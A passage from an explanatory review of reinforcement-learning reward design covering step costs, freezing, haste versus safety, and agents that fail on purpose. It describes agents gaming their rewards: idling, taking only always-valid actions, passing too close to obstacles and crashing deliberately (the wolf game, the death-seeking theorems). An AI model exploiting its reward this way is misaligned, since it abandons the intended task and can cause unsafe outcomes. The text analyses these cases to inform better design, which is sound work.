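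Unlike the agent in the corridor, these agents also had to reach the target by chance at first, because until then every step had the same reward of −1, whatever the agent did. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained, randomly moving policy hit the target in 20,000 steps, and found that this count predicted how well training would go. They settled on ten hits as enough for their setup. At that rate, the last 100,000 steps, which the learner stored, would include about 50 hits. Each update drew 256 of those steps, so about one update in eight would include a hit.

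A longer time limit doesn't always raise this count. In one task, a Franka robot arm had to bring its camera close to a bean bag. An untrained policy averaged 12.6 hits with a limit of 3 seconds and 13.0 with 6 seconds, but only 7.8 with 30 seconds. With a long limit, an agent can spend much of its time stuck where it learns little. Because step costs keep adding up across resets, the designer can shorten the limit without giving the robot an easy way to escape them.

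Vasan and colleagues used such counts to help choose the limits for four real robots, then trained each from camera images, with five runs per task. All four learned their tasks. The abstract gives two to three hours of training, but the detailed figures list about 4.4 hours of experience for Vector, a small wheeled robot, not counting resets and battery charging. The researchers compared final policies on two robot arms, and the policies trained with the step cost were only marginally faster than those trained with a guiding reward, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

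*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) provides indirect evidence that a step cost can make the goal easier to find. Zhou and colleagues extended the valley in the mountain car problem so that the car could get lost on the far side. They then trained a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and returned the car to its starting point at random moments during training. When the reward was +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, moderate resetting helped because the car found the goal more often. When the reward was −1 per step, the learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates were slightly harmful. They conclude that finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle, since the penalty gave the network something to learn from on every step.

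With 2,048 runs at each reset rate, this pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning settings separately for the two rewards, and the learning rate was 40 times higher with the step cost, so the result doesn't measure how much the step cost itself sped up learning.

### Charges that standing still avoids

In this version of mountain car, the car receives a penalty of 1 per step even when it doesn't push, whereas in the continuous version it receives no penalty for not pushing. The corridor example shows how penalizing only movement can teach an agent to stay put. We add a third action, waiting, which has no penalty, and give each move left or right a penalty of 1. All estimates start at 0, and the agent breaks ties at random.

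The estimated value of waiting stays at 0 however often the agent waits. The estimate for a move drops to −1 after one try, and from then on waiting looks better, so the agent makes each move at most once in each cell. From cell 1 it eventually goes right. To reach the goal, it must then choose right before left in each of cells 2 to 10, because a step left takes it back to a cell where it has already used its move right. The probability of this is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Otherwise, it drifts back to the wall and waits there for good. In practice, Q-learners also take occasional random actions, which would give this agent more chances to reach the goal, but its estimates would still favor waiting.

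Adding a large prize at the goal would not change those 511 runs, because the agent never receives it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports the same kind of freeze in trained neural networks. Its MysteryPath task is a grid with a visible goal and an invisible path to it. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode of up to 128 steps and changes in the next, so the agent has to find it by remembering where it fell off.

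The basic reward is +1 for reaching the goal. In the penalty version, each step off the path also costs 1/128, so even an agent that fell on every step would lose only 1. Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of network, five with memory and one without, using ten runs of 20 million steps for each. They also tried two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, which add reward when the agent sees something unfamiliar. The success rates were:

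| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with E3B | Penalty with NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Without a bonus, the penalized agents stopped falling and kept moving until time ran out. Their actions remained quite random, but only among squares they had learned were safe. Malegaonkar and colleagues call this a sampling failure, because these agents never reached the goal and so had no success to learn from. With a bonus, the runs the paper lists reached the goal for the first time within 10,000 steps.

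Even an excellent agent will fall a few times, because the path is new in each episode and the agent has to find it. They describe the best policy as unchanged by the penalty because an agent can avoid every fall, but that is true only of an agent that already knows the path. The total penalty for these falls is small, however. With E3B, the GatedDeltaNet agents fell about 7 times per episode and ended training with a success rate of 0.63, so attempting was worth roughly 0.63 − 7/128 = 0.58 before discounting, against 0 for idling. GRU agents fell 14 times and had a success rate of 0.22, so attempting was still worth about 0.11. When these networks froze, they were therefore stuck in a policy worse than one they could have learned. But for the network without memory, which had an unpenalized success rate of 0.06, eight falls per episode would be enough to make idling the better choice.

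The bonuses worked without needing to outweigh the penalty. E3B gave about 2.6 times the penalty per step, but NovelD gave only 0.3 times as much and rescued GatedDeltaNet equally well. This is probably because the agent gets the bonus and no penalty when it steps onto an unfamiliar square on the path. The bonus then only has to keep the agent moving until it reaches the goal, where the reward reinforces the behavior.

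An agent can also look busy while avoiding attempts. CyberBattleSim is a simulated computer network in which an attacking agent tries to take over machines. Most of its possible actions are invalid, especially "connect", which needs the right combination of machine, port and stolen credentials. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, replaced each invalid action with a random valid one and compared three ways of rewarding the agent when this happened:

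| Reward after an invalid action | Score |
|---|---|
| A penalty of 1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| Always 0 | 359 |

The penalized agent chose only actions that were always valid, even though they earned nothing, and it never tried "connect". Suppose one combination in a hundred works and earns a reward of 50. Without a penalty for errors, a random try earns 0.5 on average. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it loses 0.49 on average. The agent needs many random tries to find the combination that works, and the penalty makes it stop trying before it does.

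The zero in the first row is striking, but the difference between the other two scores is less certain. Kunz and colleagues report no margins of error for this comparison. Later in the paper, an agent of the same type, also trained with a reward of 0 for invalid actions, scored 320.6 ± 34.1 on the undefended network, about midway between 283 and 359. Those two treatments also differ in a second way, because an agent that received the replacement's reward was learning from actions it hadn't chosen.

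### Where a charge on attempts does no harm

Together, these studies suggest that penalizing every time step pushes an agent to search, because it comes to value familiar actions less than untried ones, while penalizing only attempts to act can lead it to stop trying. But Malegaonkar and colleagues' own results include an exception to the second effect. In their MemoryS13 task, the agent has to look at an object, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. They applied a penalty of 1/845 to every action except one called "done", in episodes of up to 845 steps, so the agent could avoid the penalty completely by doing nothing. The GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents didn't freeze, and they succeeded about half the time with or without the penalty, the same rate as guessing at the junction.

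The main text attributes the difference from MysteryPath to MemoryS13 having no state where the agent can stay without a penalty, but the appendix describes the penalty-free action as a way to do exactly that. A better explanation may be that random guessing already earns a positive return in MemoryS13. An agent that walks to the junction in 50 moves and picks an object at random loses 50/845, or about 0.06, and gains 0.5 on average, which it will probably discover early in training. In MysteryPath, an agent has to learn a good deal before its attempts earn more than they lose. Until its first success, episodes differ only in how often it fell, so even a tiny penalty determines what it learns.

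An agent can also freeze without a penalty. In a further version of MysteryPath, the agent earned a tenth of 1/128 for stepping onto a square it had already visited, and falling carried no penalty. These rewards could add up to at most about 0.16 after discounting, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Without any other bonus, the five networks with memory fell to success rates between 0.02 and 0.07. Whether an agent freezes depends on how trying compares with the safest alternative, and a small reward for staying on known squares can change that comparison as easily as a penalty for leaving them.

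The learning method may also explain part of the contrast. The agents that did well with a step cost used Q-learning or soft actor-critic, which estimate the value of actions, including ones the agent hasn't just taken. The agents that froze used PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy based on how recent actions turned out and have no optimistic estimates of untried actions to encourage exploration. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Q-learner in the corridor explores under one penalty and freezes under the other. Still, none of these studies trained the same agent under both kinds of penalty.

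MysteryPath would be a good place to test a step cost. If every step carried a penalty of 1/128 and falls carried no extra penalty, the agent would lose 1 in an unsuccessful episode whether it probed for the path or moved around on safe squares. The penalty would no longer discourage probing, although PPO would still have to reach the goal by chance before it could learn anything from finishing early. Adding the step cost to the existing fall penalty would be less useful, because an unsuccessful episode with ten falls would still lose 10/128 more than one with none.

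## How does paying for time lead to hurry and risk?

A step cost that gets an agent moving also rewards it for finishing sooner, and the quickest way to do a task is often not the safest. Suppose an agent can choose between a careful route and a shortcut that saves k steps but raises the probability of failure by Δp. Write L for what a failure loses, meaning the prize that no longer arrives plus any penalty for failing. Without discounting, the shortcut has the higher expected return when

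c × k > Δp × L

The left side is the step cost that the shortcut avoids, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra failures. If failure ends the episode, it also stops further step costs, so the true loss is slightly smaller than L.

Suppose the delivery robot has had more practice. Going straight past the stairs takes 8 steps, and it falls 3% of the time. Keeping to the far wall takes 12 steps, and it falls 1% of the time. A fall loses the prize of 1 and incurs the penalty of 10, so L is 11. The shortcut loses 0.02 × 11 = 0.22 on average and saves 4c, so it should pay once c is above 0.055. Here are the exact returns, if a fall happens halfway along either route:

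| Step cost | Far wall (1% falls) | Straight past (3% falls) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Raising the charge from 0.05 to 0.06 triples the number of falls, although the penalty for falling hasn't changed. The robot has an accurate estimate of the odds of falling and takes the route with the higher return. If the designer had set the fall penalty at 1 instead of 10, L would be 2, and the shortcut would become the better route at about c = 0.01, the charge that was enough to get the idle robot moving.

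At this level of skill, the robot doesn't need a step cost to stop it from waiting, because both routes return more than 0 without one. A step cost that was useful early in training can therefore become unnecessary later, when it affects only how carefully the robot moves.

Most robots can choose among many routes, passing an obstacle at 30, 20 or 10 centimetres. The agent gains by cutting the corner more closely until saving another step adds more risk than the step is worth. In a simulator, obstacles often have sharp boundaries, so moving closer adds no risk until contact. Δp is then zero, and even a tiny step cost moves the best path right up to the surface.

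### An arm that passes too close

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) studies this case with a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The tip of the arm has to reach a goal behind two upright pillars, and every straight path from the start hits at least one of them. The pillars stand in almost the same place in every episode, drifting by up to 15 mm, so the arm can learn roughly where they are. But it observes only its own position and velocity and the goal's position, so it can't see the pillars' current positions or widths.

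On each step, the arm receives a step cost of 0.05 and a penalty equal to its distance from the goal in metres. Each step inside a pillar adds a penalty of 0.2. The simulated pillars are not solid, so the arm can pass through one and carry on. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. The arm also receives a small reward for progress and a small penalty for jerky motion.

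Hao compared this reward with a version that adds a proximity penalty when the arm is within 80 mm of a pillar's surface. The penalty grows as the arm gets closer, reaching 1.5 per step at the surface. That version also penalizes passing over the top of the pillars, but no trained arm rose high enough to incur that penalty.

Over 30 training runs of each version, the arm came within 9.6 mm of a pillar on average without the proximity term, and within 47.9 mm with it. The wider path was about 19% longer. Hao then tested the trained arms on wider pillars than they had met in training, where the radius was always 0.03 m. The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which the arm reached the goal without entering a pillar:

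| Pillar radius | Without proximity term | With proximity term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 m | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 0.035 m | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.040 m | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.045 m | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 0.050 m | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.055 m | 9.5% | 89.4% |

Because the arm can't see the pillars, it follows the same path whatever their size. Widening them by 25 mm reduces an average gap of 47.9 mm to 22.9 mm, while a gap of 9.6 mm disappears by the third row of the table. At the training radius, the difference in safe success between the arms with and without the proximity term is too small to distinguish from chance. The arm without the term entered a pillar in 6.5% of episodes there, while the arm with it never did but failed to reach the goal in 5.7%. A designer who compared only safe success rates at that radius could not have predicted how differently the two versions cope with wider pillars.

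Raising the collision penalty helped little. Hao removed the proximity term and increased the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten runs at each value. At the largest radius, only 1 of the 10 runs with a penalty of 5 and 2 of the 10 with a penalty of 10 kept a safe success rate of at least 50%, while all 30 runs with the proximity term did. The inequality explains most of this. A higher collision penalty raises L, but multiplying L by 50 makes no difference where Δp is zero. Because the pillars drift, the arm benefits from keeping some distance, and the average gap did grow to 17.3 mm with a penalty of 10. But the arm gains nothing from allowing for pillars 25 mm wider than any it has encountered.

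Hao concedes that a still larger penalty might work better, but it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found such a limit in training simulated pedestrians. They reached their destinations reliably with a collision penalty of around 0.05, and did worse when the penalty was much higher or lower.

In 20 further runs without the proximity term, Hao gave the arm the position of each pillar and its distance from the surface, but it still hit a pillar in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and in 83.1% at the largest. He suggests, but didn't test, that the penalty for contact was too small to make a detour worthwhile. This is plausible because when the arm is 0.2 m from the goal, one more step of delay adds 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 to the total penalty, which is more than one step inside a pillar adds.

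Two other learning methods, soft actor-critic and TD3, produced the same pattern. Without the proximity term, their safe success rates at the largest radius were 2.9% and 5.1%, compared with 85.1% and 85.5% with it. The arm's closeness to the pillars is therefore not specific to PPO, the method used in the main experiments.

In Hao's preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy without the proximity term collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training. Hao therefore let the arm pass through the pillars. He treats the collapse as a failure to learn and gives no further figures for those runs. One likely contributor is that a collision also stopped the per-step penalties. An arm that stays 0.3 m from the goal for all 100 steps loses 35 in reward, so an arm that can't yet reach the goal does far better by crashing at once.

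### How much of this is due to the step cost?

Hao acknowledges that no run in his study varies the step cost. The distance term in the reward also penalizes delay, since the agent loses more reward for every extra step it spends away from the goal.

His simplest reward kept only the distance term, the collision penalty and the step cost, and the policies trained on it had an average return of −2.27. If they took about ten steps, as the other policies without the proximity term did, the step cost would account for roughly 0.5 of that loss and the distance term for most of the other 1.8. In the versions with a prize of 5 for arriving, discounting at 0.99 also reduces the prize by about 0.05 for each step of delay, as much as the step cost does. So an arm trained with no step cost would probably still have passed close to the pillars.

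Hao came closest to testing this by changing the weight of the proximity penalty, with ten runs per setting. Halving it reduced the average gap from 46.5 mm to 25.0 mm, and collisions at the largest radius rose from 5.8% to 42.8%. Doubling it widened the gap to 67.8 mm, but 3 of the 10 runs almost never reached the goal. So the gap depends on how large the proximity penalty is relative to everything that makes the arm hurry, and too large a penalty can stop the arm from doing the task.

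The study also covers only one simulated task, with an unusually small penalty for collisions. It provides good evidence that a policy can succeed in most episodes under training conditions yet have almost no margin for error, but much weaker evidence about how that margin changes as the step cost rises.

### Crossing a road

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) reports an old but more direct test, in which a simulated car turned at a T-junction without traffic lights. The car chose how hard to accelerate or brake every quarter of a second, and each choice carried a cost. Raising this cost made the car cross sooner but collide more often. The paper plots this trade-off for right turns but does not list the values.

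A planning program controlled the car by simulating possible futures from the current moment and picking the action with the highest expected reward. Because the car didn't learn by trial and error, the usual failures of training can't explain the extra collisions, which makes the finding more informative about incentives.

For their main comparison, Bouton and colleagues chose a cautious setting, with a penalty of about 5 per action, a penalty of 2,000 for a collision and a reward of 100 for crossing. One second of delay then lowers the total reward by about 20, and a collision lowers it by 2,100. Before discounting, an agent maximizing reward would accept an added collision risk of up to 20/2,100, or nearly 1%, to save one second, which few passengers would accept.

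Bouton and colleagues ran the planner 1,000 times per scenario against a simple rule that waits until every approaching car is at least 4.5 seconds away. On right turns neither had a collision. On left turns the planner crossed 0.4 seconds sooner on average but collided in 0.2% of runs, while the rule had no collisions. The time saved adds about 8 to the planner's reward and the extra collisions subtract about 4, so under that reward this was roughly a good trade. But two collisions in 1,000 runs are too few to show a real difference, and Bouton and colleagues offer another explanation, that the planner predicted other cars' movements poorly. Its predictions 2.5 seconds ahead were off by 2.15 metres on average.

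Other drivers also lost time. They spent about twice as long braking for the planner as for the rule on left turns, and about three times as long on right turns. The reward penalized the car for its own delay but not for theirs, so it did not discourage cutting in.

Researchers have trained driving policies with similar time penalties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists one published reward for crossing intersections that gives −0.01 every 200 milliseconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Suppose the car can wait five seconds, or 25 steps, for a completely safe gap. Waiting loses 0.25, and a collision scores 11 less than getting across, so going now has the higher expected reward if the risk of collision is below 0.25/11, or about 2.3%.

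The discount factor in that study was 0.99. If it applies to every step, waiting also reduces the value of the reward. The safe crossing is then worth 0.778 − 0.222 = 0.556 from the start, and going at once is better at any risk below 4.0%. A designer who considered only the step cost would underestimate the time pressure by almost half.

### Robots among people

Reward functions for robots that move through crowds differ widely in how heavily they penalize a collision relative to delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (2023) uses −2 per step, −200 for a collision and +200 for reaching the goal, so a collision loses as much reward as 100 steps of delay. *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) deducts 10 per step and 50 or 150 for a collision, depending on the robot's speed, so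 a collision loses only as much as 5 or 15 steps. It also deducts 1,500 when the robot runs out of time.

These ratios can mislead, because other rewards may cancel the step cost. In the 2023 design, the robot also gets +1 whenever it moves closer to the goal and +1 whenever it turns more directly towards it, so the rewards for a step that does both add up to zero. The −2 is meant to stop the robot from collecting these bonuses repeatedly by moving back and forth near the goal, and it puts little pressure on a robot already making progress.

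De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, varied the time penalty. They trained a wheeled robot to drive past a standing person and three obstacles to a goal 6 to 12 metres away. A collision brought a penalty of 1,000 and ended the episode. Each 0.2-second step brought a time penalty of 10 multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The other objectives were keeping away from the person and imitating a demonstrated path. The robot received the weights as input, so a single policy could change its behavior without retraining.

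With more weight on time, the robot took shorter paths and passed closer to the person. At full weight, each second of delay reduced its reward by 50 and a collision reduced it by 1,000, so the robot could have gained by accepting up to 5% more collision risk to save one second, or somewhat less once the lost progress towards the goal is included. Yet it had no collisions in 3,300 test runs with 33 combinations of weights. There were also no collisions when a person approached the robot, which had never happened in training, or in trials on two real robots.

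This result is consistent with the inequality, under which a shortcut is risky only if it raises the probability of failure. The robot could detect the obstacles and knew where the person was, so it could probably pass closer without hitting anything. When de Heuvel and colleagues withheld the person's position, the collision rate rose to 2.7%. None of the 3,300 runs ended in a collision, but only about 200 of them put the full weight on time, so a 1% collision rate under that extreme time pressure could easily have gone unnoticed. Collision counts also don't measure how people feel about a robot that passes close to them.

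The learning method made a larger difference than the weight on time. De Heuvel and colleagues trained two simpler versions on the same rewards, which collided in 53.2% and 44.4% of runs. Those figures average over all the weights, so they don't show that the time penalty caused the collisions. However, one of the two versions failed in every run with the full weight on time. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) reports a similar contrast in a task called FleeNav, where one method had a low success rate when time efficiency had priority and another had a success rate above 70% under every weighting.

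Some recent designs penalize haste as well as delay. *GLST* (2026), a system for robots that visit a series of goals, combines a constant step cost, which discourages idling and detours, with penalties on speed and collision force. The speed penalty discourages the robot from driving aggressively to save time.

### Conversations that end too soon

In a dialogue, being careful often means asking another question. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) scores systems that help users with a task, giving 20 for success and subtracting 1 for each turn, up to a limit of 25 turns. An extra turn therefore raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of giving the user the right answer now, and one more question would raise this to 84%. The question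 gains 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 on average but loses 1 for the extra turn, so the highest-scoring policy skips it, and 4 more users in every 100 get the wrong answer.

The same choice arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), an agent can ask about one clinical finding at a time or commit to a decision, which ends the case. Each question subtracts 0.03 from the reward, so a decision worth 0.90 yields 0.81 after three questions. If a wrong decision were worth 0, a question would have to raise the chance of the right one by more than 3.3 percentage points to be worth asking. If a wrong decision were worth −10, a gain of about 0.3 points would be enough. A deduction that is harmless when mistakes are heavily penalized can therefore make an agent careless when they aren't.

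*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) tested a range of cost penalties on an agent that decides which medical information to acquire before it makes a diagnosis. The penalty discourages the agent from acquiring too much. As the penalty rose, the agent spent less and its diagnoses became less accurate, and neither trend reversed within the range tested. Spending less didn't always lower the cost per correct diagnosis, because an agent that stopped too early could be wrong. This penalty applies to the cost of information rather than to time, but the agent can avoid it in the same way, by deciding sooner.

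The accuracy a hurried agent loses depends on which questions it skips. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limited the number of turns instead of penalizing each one. The quality of its diagnoses and recommendations rose quickly over the first few turns, then flattened as patients had less left to tell. A small penalty per turn might therefore remove only late questions that add little, while a larger one would start to remove the early questions the diagnosis depends on.

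A penalty per turn can also make an agent more successful. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trained language models to play Twenty Questions, in which one player identifies a hidden object by asking questions. The reward included a constant penalty per turn, added mainly for efficiency. Of all the signals used to stabilize training, this penalty had the largest effect on the success rate. This is probably because a wasted question doesn't make the final guess any safer, and the model can save turns by asking more informative questions, which also help it find the answer. Success was measured on the training set, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carries over to new games.

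## Why do some agents choose to fail early?

A hurried agent accepts a higher risk of failure to save time. If its prospects are poor enough, it may do better to fail on purpose, because failure ends the episode and the step costs stop. Simple arithmetic determines when this behavior, called death-seeking, gives a higher return than continuing.

### When failing beats carrying on

Suppose the agent can fail immediately at a cost of K, after which no reward or charge arrives. Its return from that point is −K. If it carries on, it collects further rewards worth R on average and pays the step cost c for another D steps on average, with both discounted if γ is below 1. Failing has the higher return when

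−K > R − cD, which is the same as K < cD − R

Failing early is better for the agent when the penalty for failing is smaller than the future penalties for continuing minus the future reward. Both future amounts depend on how the agent would continue. If failing is better than every possible way of continuing, it is the best policy. If it is better only than the ways the agent has learned so far, there may be a better policy that the agent hasn't found.

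If the delivery robot has a step cost of 0.05 and a fall penalty of only 0.5, a successful delivery on step 8 returns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the robot delivers. If the door is locked, R is 0. Waiting out all twenty steps then loses 1, while walking to the stairs and falling on step 4 loses 4 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the robot's best policy is to fall down the stairs on purpose. A larger delivery reward would make no difference, because the robot can't earn it.

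The result changes if the robot discovers the lock only when it reaches the door on step 8. Walking four steps back to the stairs and falling would still lose 0.7, but waiting for the remaining twelve steps loses only 0.6, so the robot waits. With a time limit, an agent has fewer penalized steps left as the episode goes on, so it has less incentive to fail.

An agent's preference for failing early depends on an assumption that designers seldom write down, that everything after the end of an episode has a value of zero. In ordinary Q-learning, as *ReBound* (2026) illustrates for fast driving, the target for a collision that ends the episode is just the collision's own reward. Suppose a stuck car receives a reward of −0.05 per step, with γ = 0.99. Staying stuck forever is worth −0.05/0.01 = −5, but a crash with a penalty of 1 has a target of −0.05 − 1 = −1.05, so the agent correctly learns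 that crashing is better.

Current designs can leave a fairly small gap between the penalty for failing and the total penalty for continuing. In *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026), the rocket loses 15 points for the mildest crash, about as much as it would lose over 16 decisions at the maximum running penalty, although it also earns reward for progress.

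### Why the sign of the reward matters

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves how two ideal agents behave when every reward has the same sign. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and AIμ is a version that knows its environment from the start. Neither could run on a real computer.

Martin and colleagues define an agent's death as the point when its environment stops sending it observations and rewards, so that it can take no further actions. If the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to 0.7, they interpret the missing 0.3 as the probability of death.

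Their Theorem 5 shows that, for an agent maximizing expected reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. An expected return is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities. Death removes terms from that sum, which gives the same total as setting them to zero. Death therefore has a value of zero even if nobody assigns it one.

Two further theorems follow for AIμ:

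- **Theorem 7:** if rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- **Theorem 8:** if rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs are short. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. If rewards are non-negative, some other action has a value above 0, because the proof excludes situations in which every action is worth 0. If rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent alive has a value below 0.

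A designer can turn the first agent into the second by subtracting 1 from each reward, which moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Suppose the best way of surviving earns 0.6 per step:

| Rewards | Average per step if the agent survives | Average per step if it dies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 subtracted from each reward while alive | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 subtracted in the death state as well | −0.4 | −1 |

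Subtracting 1 from each reward is the same as adding a step cost of 1. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but here the agent can escape the cost by dying. Applying the shift in the death state too, as in the last row, restores the original ranking. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is always harmless because zero stays zero.

The theorems apply only to certain and immediate death, so Theorem 7 doesn't imply that an agent will be cautious. An agent would accept a 10% risk of immediate death to raise its reward per step from 0.5 to 0.6, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is still more than 0.5. When some rewards are positive and others negative, as in most practical tasks, the designer can't tell from the sign alone whether the agent will choose to fail early, and has to compare K with cD − R.

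An agent that doesn't know its environment also has trouble learning about its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risky step. Suppose an agent thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it would put the chance of the dangerous case at about 11%. Only its own death could prove the danger, and it can't learn from that. In ordinary training, by contrast, each ending goes into the training data and another episode begins, so agents can learn from thousands of failures that failing stops the step penalties.

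Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use death-seeking as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous too, and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. Under Theorem 8, its designers could also never give it a positive reward for doing its job.

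### The wolf that ran into a rock

In 2021, a simple computer game became a popular example of death-seeking on the Chinese internet. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing about AI, retells the story from an article by the outlet Xinzhiyuan. The designers trained a program to control a wolf hunting sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for running into a rock and 0.1 for every second of delay.

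After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a rock, which killed it and stopped the time penalty. Many people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, saw their own burnout in its behavior.

Ten fruitless seconds cost the wolf as much as the rock. Suppose a chase lasts 20 seconds whether or not it succeeds, and the alternative is to hit a nearby rock at once. If the wolf succeeds with probability p, the chase is worth 10p − 2, and the rock is worth −1. Chasing pays when

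10p − 2 > −1, so p > 10%

The longer a chase takes, the higher the wolf's chance of success must be for the chase to be worthwhile. A 60-second chase is worthwhile only if the wolf succeeds more than half the time, and a chase longer than 110 seconds isn't worthwhile even if the catch is guaranteed.

A real wolf could also give up halfway through the chase and hit the rock then. Another second of chasing lowers its score by 0.1. A catch in that second gains it 11: 10 for the sheep plus the 1 it would have lost at the rock. The extra second is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a catch in that second is above 0.1/11, or about 0.9%, which is a low threshold for a wolf with any real skill.

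ChinAI presents the wolf as a misspecified system, meaning its rewards didn't capture what the designers wanted. But one of those designers, known as Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and that with more iterations the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep.

If he is right, the same rewards favoured the rock for a clumsy wolf and hunting for a skilled one. A beginner that catches a sheep in 5% of its 20-second chases loses 1.5 per chase on average, so the rock is the better choice. But the wolf gets no hunting practice in episodes that end at the rock, which fits the report that it got worse before it got better. The evidence is one designer's recollection, retold in a news article that gives no catch rates. Another change between the training runs could also have contributed.

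### Telling a trap from a best policy

An agent that fails on purpose may be following the best policy under its reward, or it may be in a learning trap. Its behaviour looks the same either way. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, distinguishes these cases using a program that teaches students Q-learning.

The program's agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away, and two pits are only four steps away. Reaching the goal or falling into a pit ends the episode. The goal normally gives +10, a pit −10 and any other step −0.1, with γ = 0.95.

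When Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5, the agent learned to go into a pit in all ten training runs. From the starting corner, a trip to the pit is worth only 4.00, compared with 6.38 for a trip to the goal. The agent got stuck on the worse choice, probably because random wandering reaches a pit much sooner than the goal. The pit becomes the best choice once its reward exceeds 7.774, so at +20 an agent would still go into the pit and would be right to do so.

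To tell the cases apart, Jueng compared the agent's behaviour with the best policy, found by value iteration. This method uses the rules of the grid, rather than trial and error, to recalculate the value of every square until the values stop changing.

Jueng's edited pits reward the agent for failing, whereas a step cost makes failure attractive by making the alternatives worse. The same grid shows this second case if the pits are reset to −10 and the step cost, c, is raised. An agent that wanders forever loses c/(1 − 0.95) = 20c, so falling into a pit is better than wandering once c is above 0.5. But an agent that knows the way to the goal should still go there until c reaches about 4.9. Between those two values, an agent that hasn't found the goal does better by failing than by wandering, even though failing isn't the best policy.

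Nobody can calculate the best policy in most real tasks, but the designer can still test for a trap by finding one policy with a higher return than failing early. That policy could come from a hand-written script, a person controlling the agent, or an agent trained on an easier version of the task, as long as the designer scores it with the same rewards, discount factor and time limit. For the wolf, a scripted hunter that succeeded in half of its 20-second chases would prove the rock was a trap, because it would average 0.5 × 10 − 2 = +3, against −1 for the rock.

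The test is less conclusive if every alternative scores lower, because failing may be optimal or the designer may not have tried a good enough alternative. If an agent stops failing after longer training, it was trapped, but if it keeps failing, it may be trapped or failing may be optimal. The collapse that Hao saw when collisions ended the episode was probably a trap, because other arms safely reached the goal, which carried a reward of 5.

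The two diagnoses call for different responses. A trapped agent may recover through practice or exploration without a change to its reward, as Sdust says the wolf did. But if failing is the best policy, more training only makes the agent fail more reliably.

### When a program learns the reward

In the examples so far, a person chose the sign of each reward. In imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, the sign can come from a formula chosen without considering the end of the episode.

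A popular method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains a second program, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and rewards the agent for actions that pass as the expert's. Write q for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examine three common ways to turn q into a reward, the last of them from a related method called AIRL:

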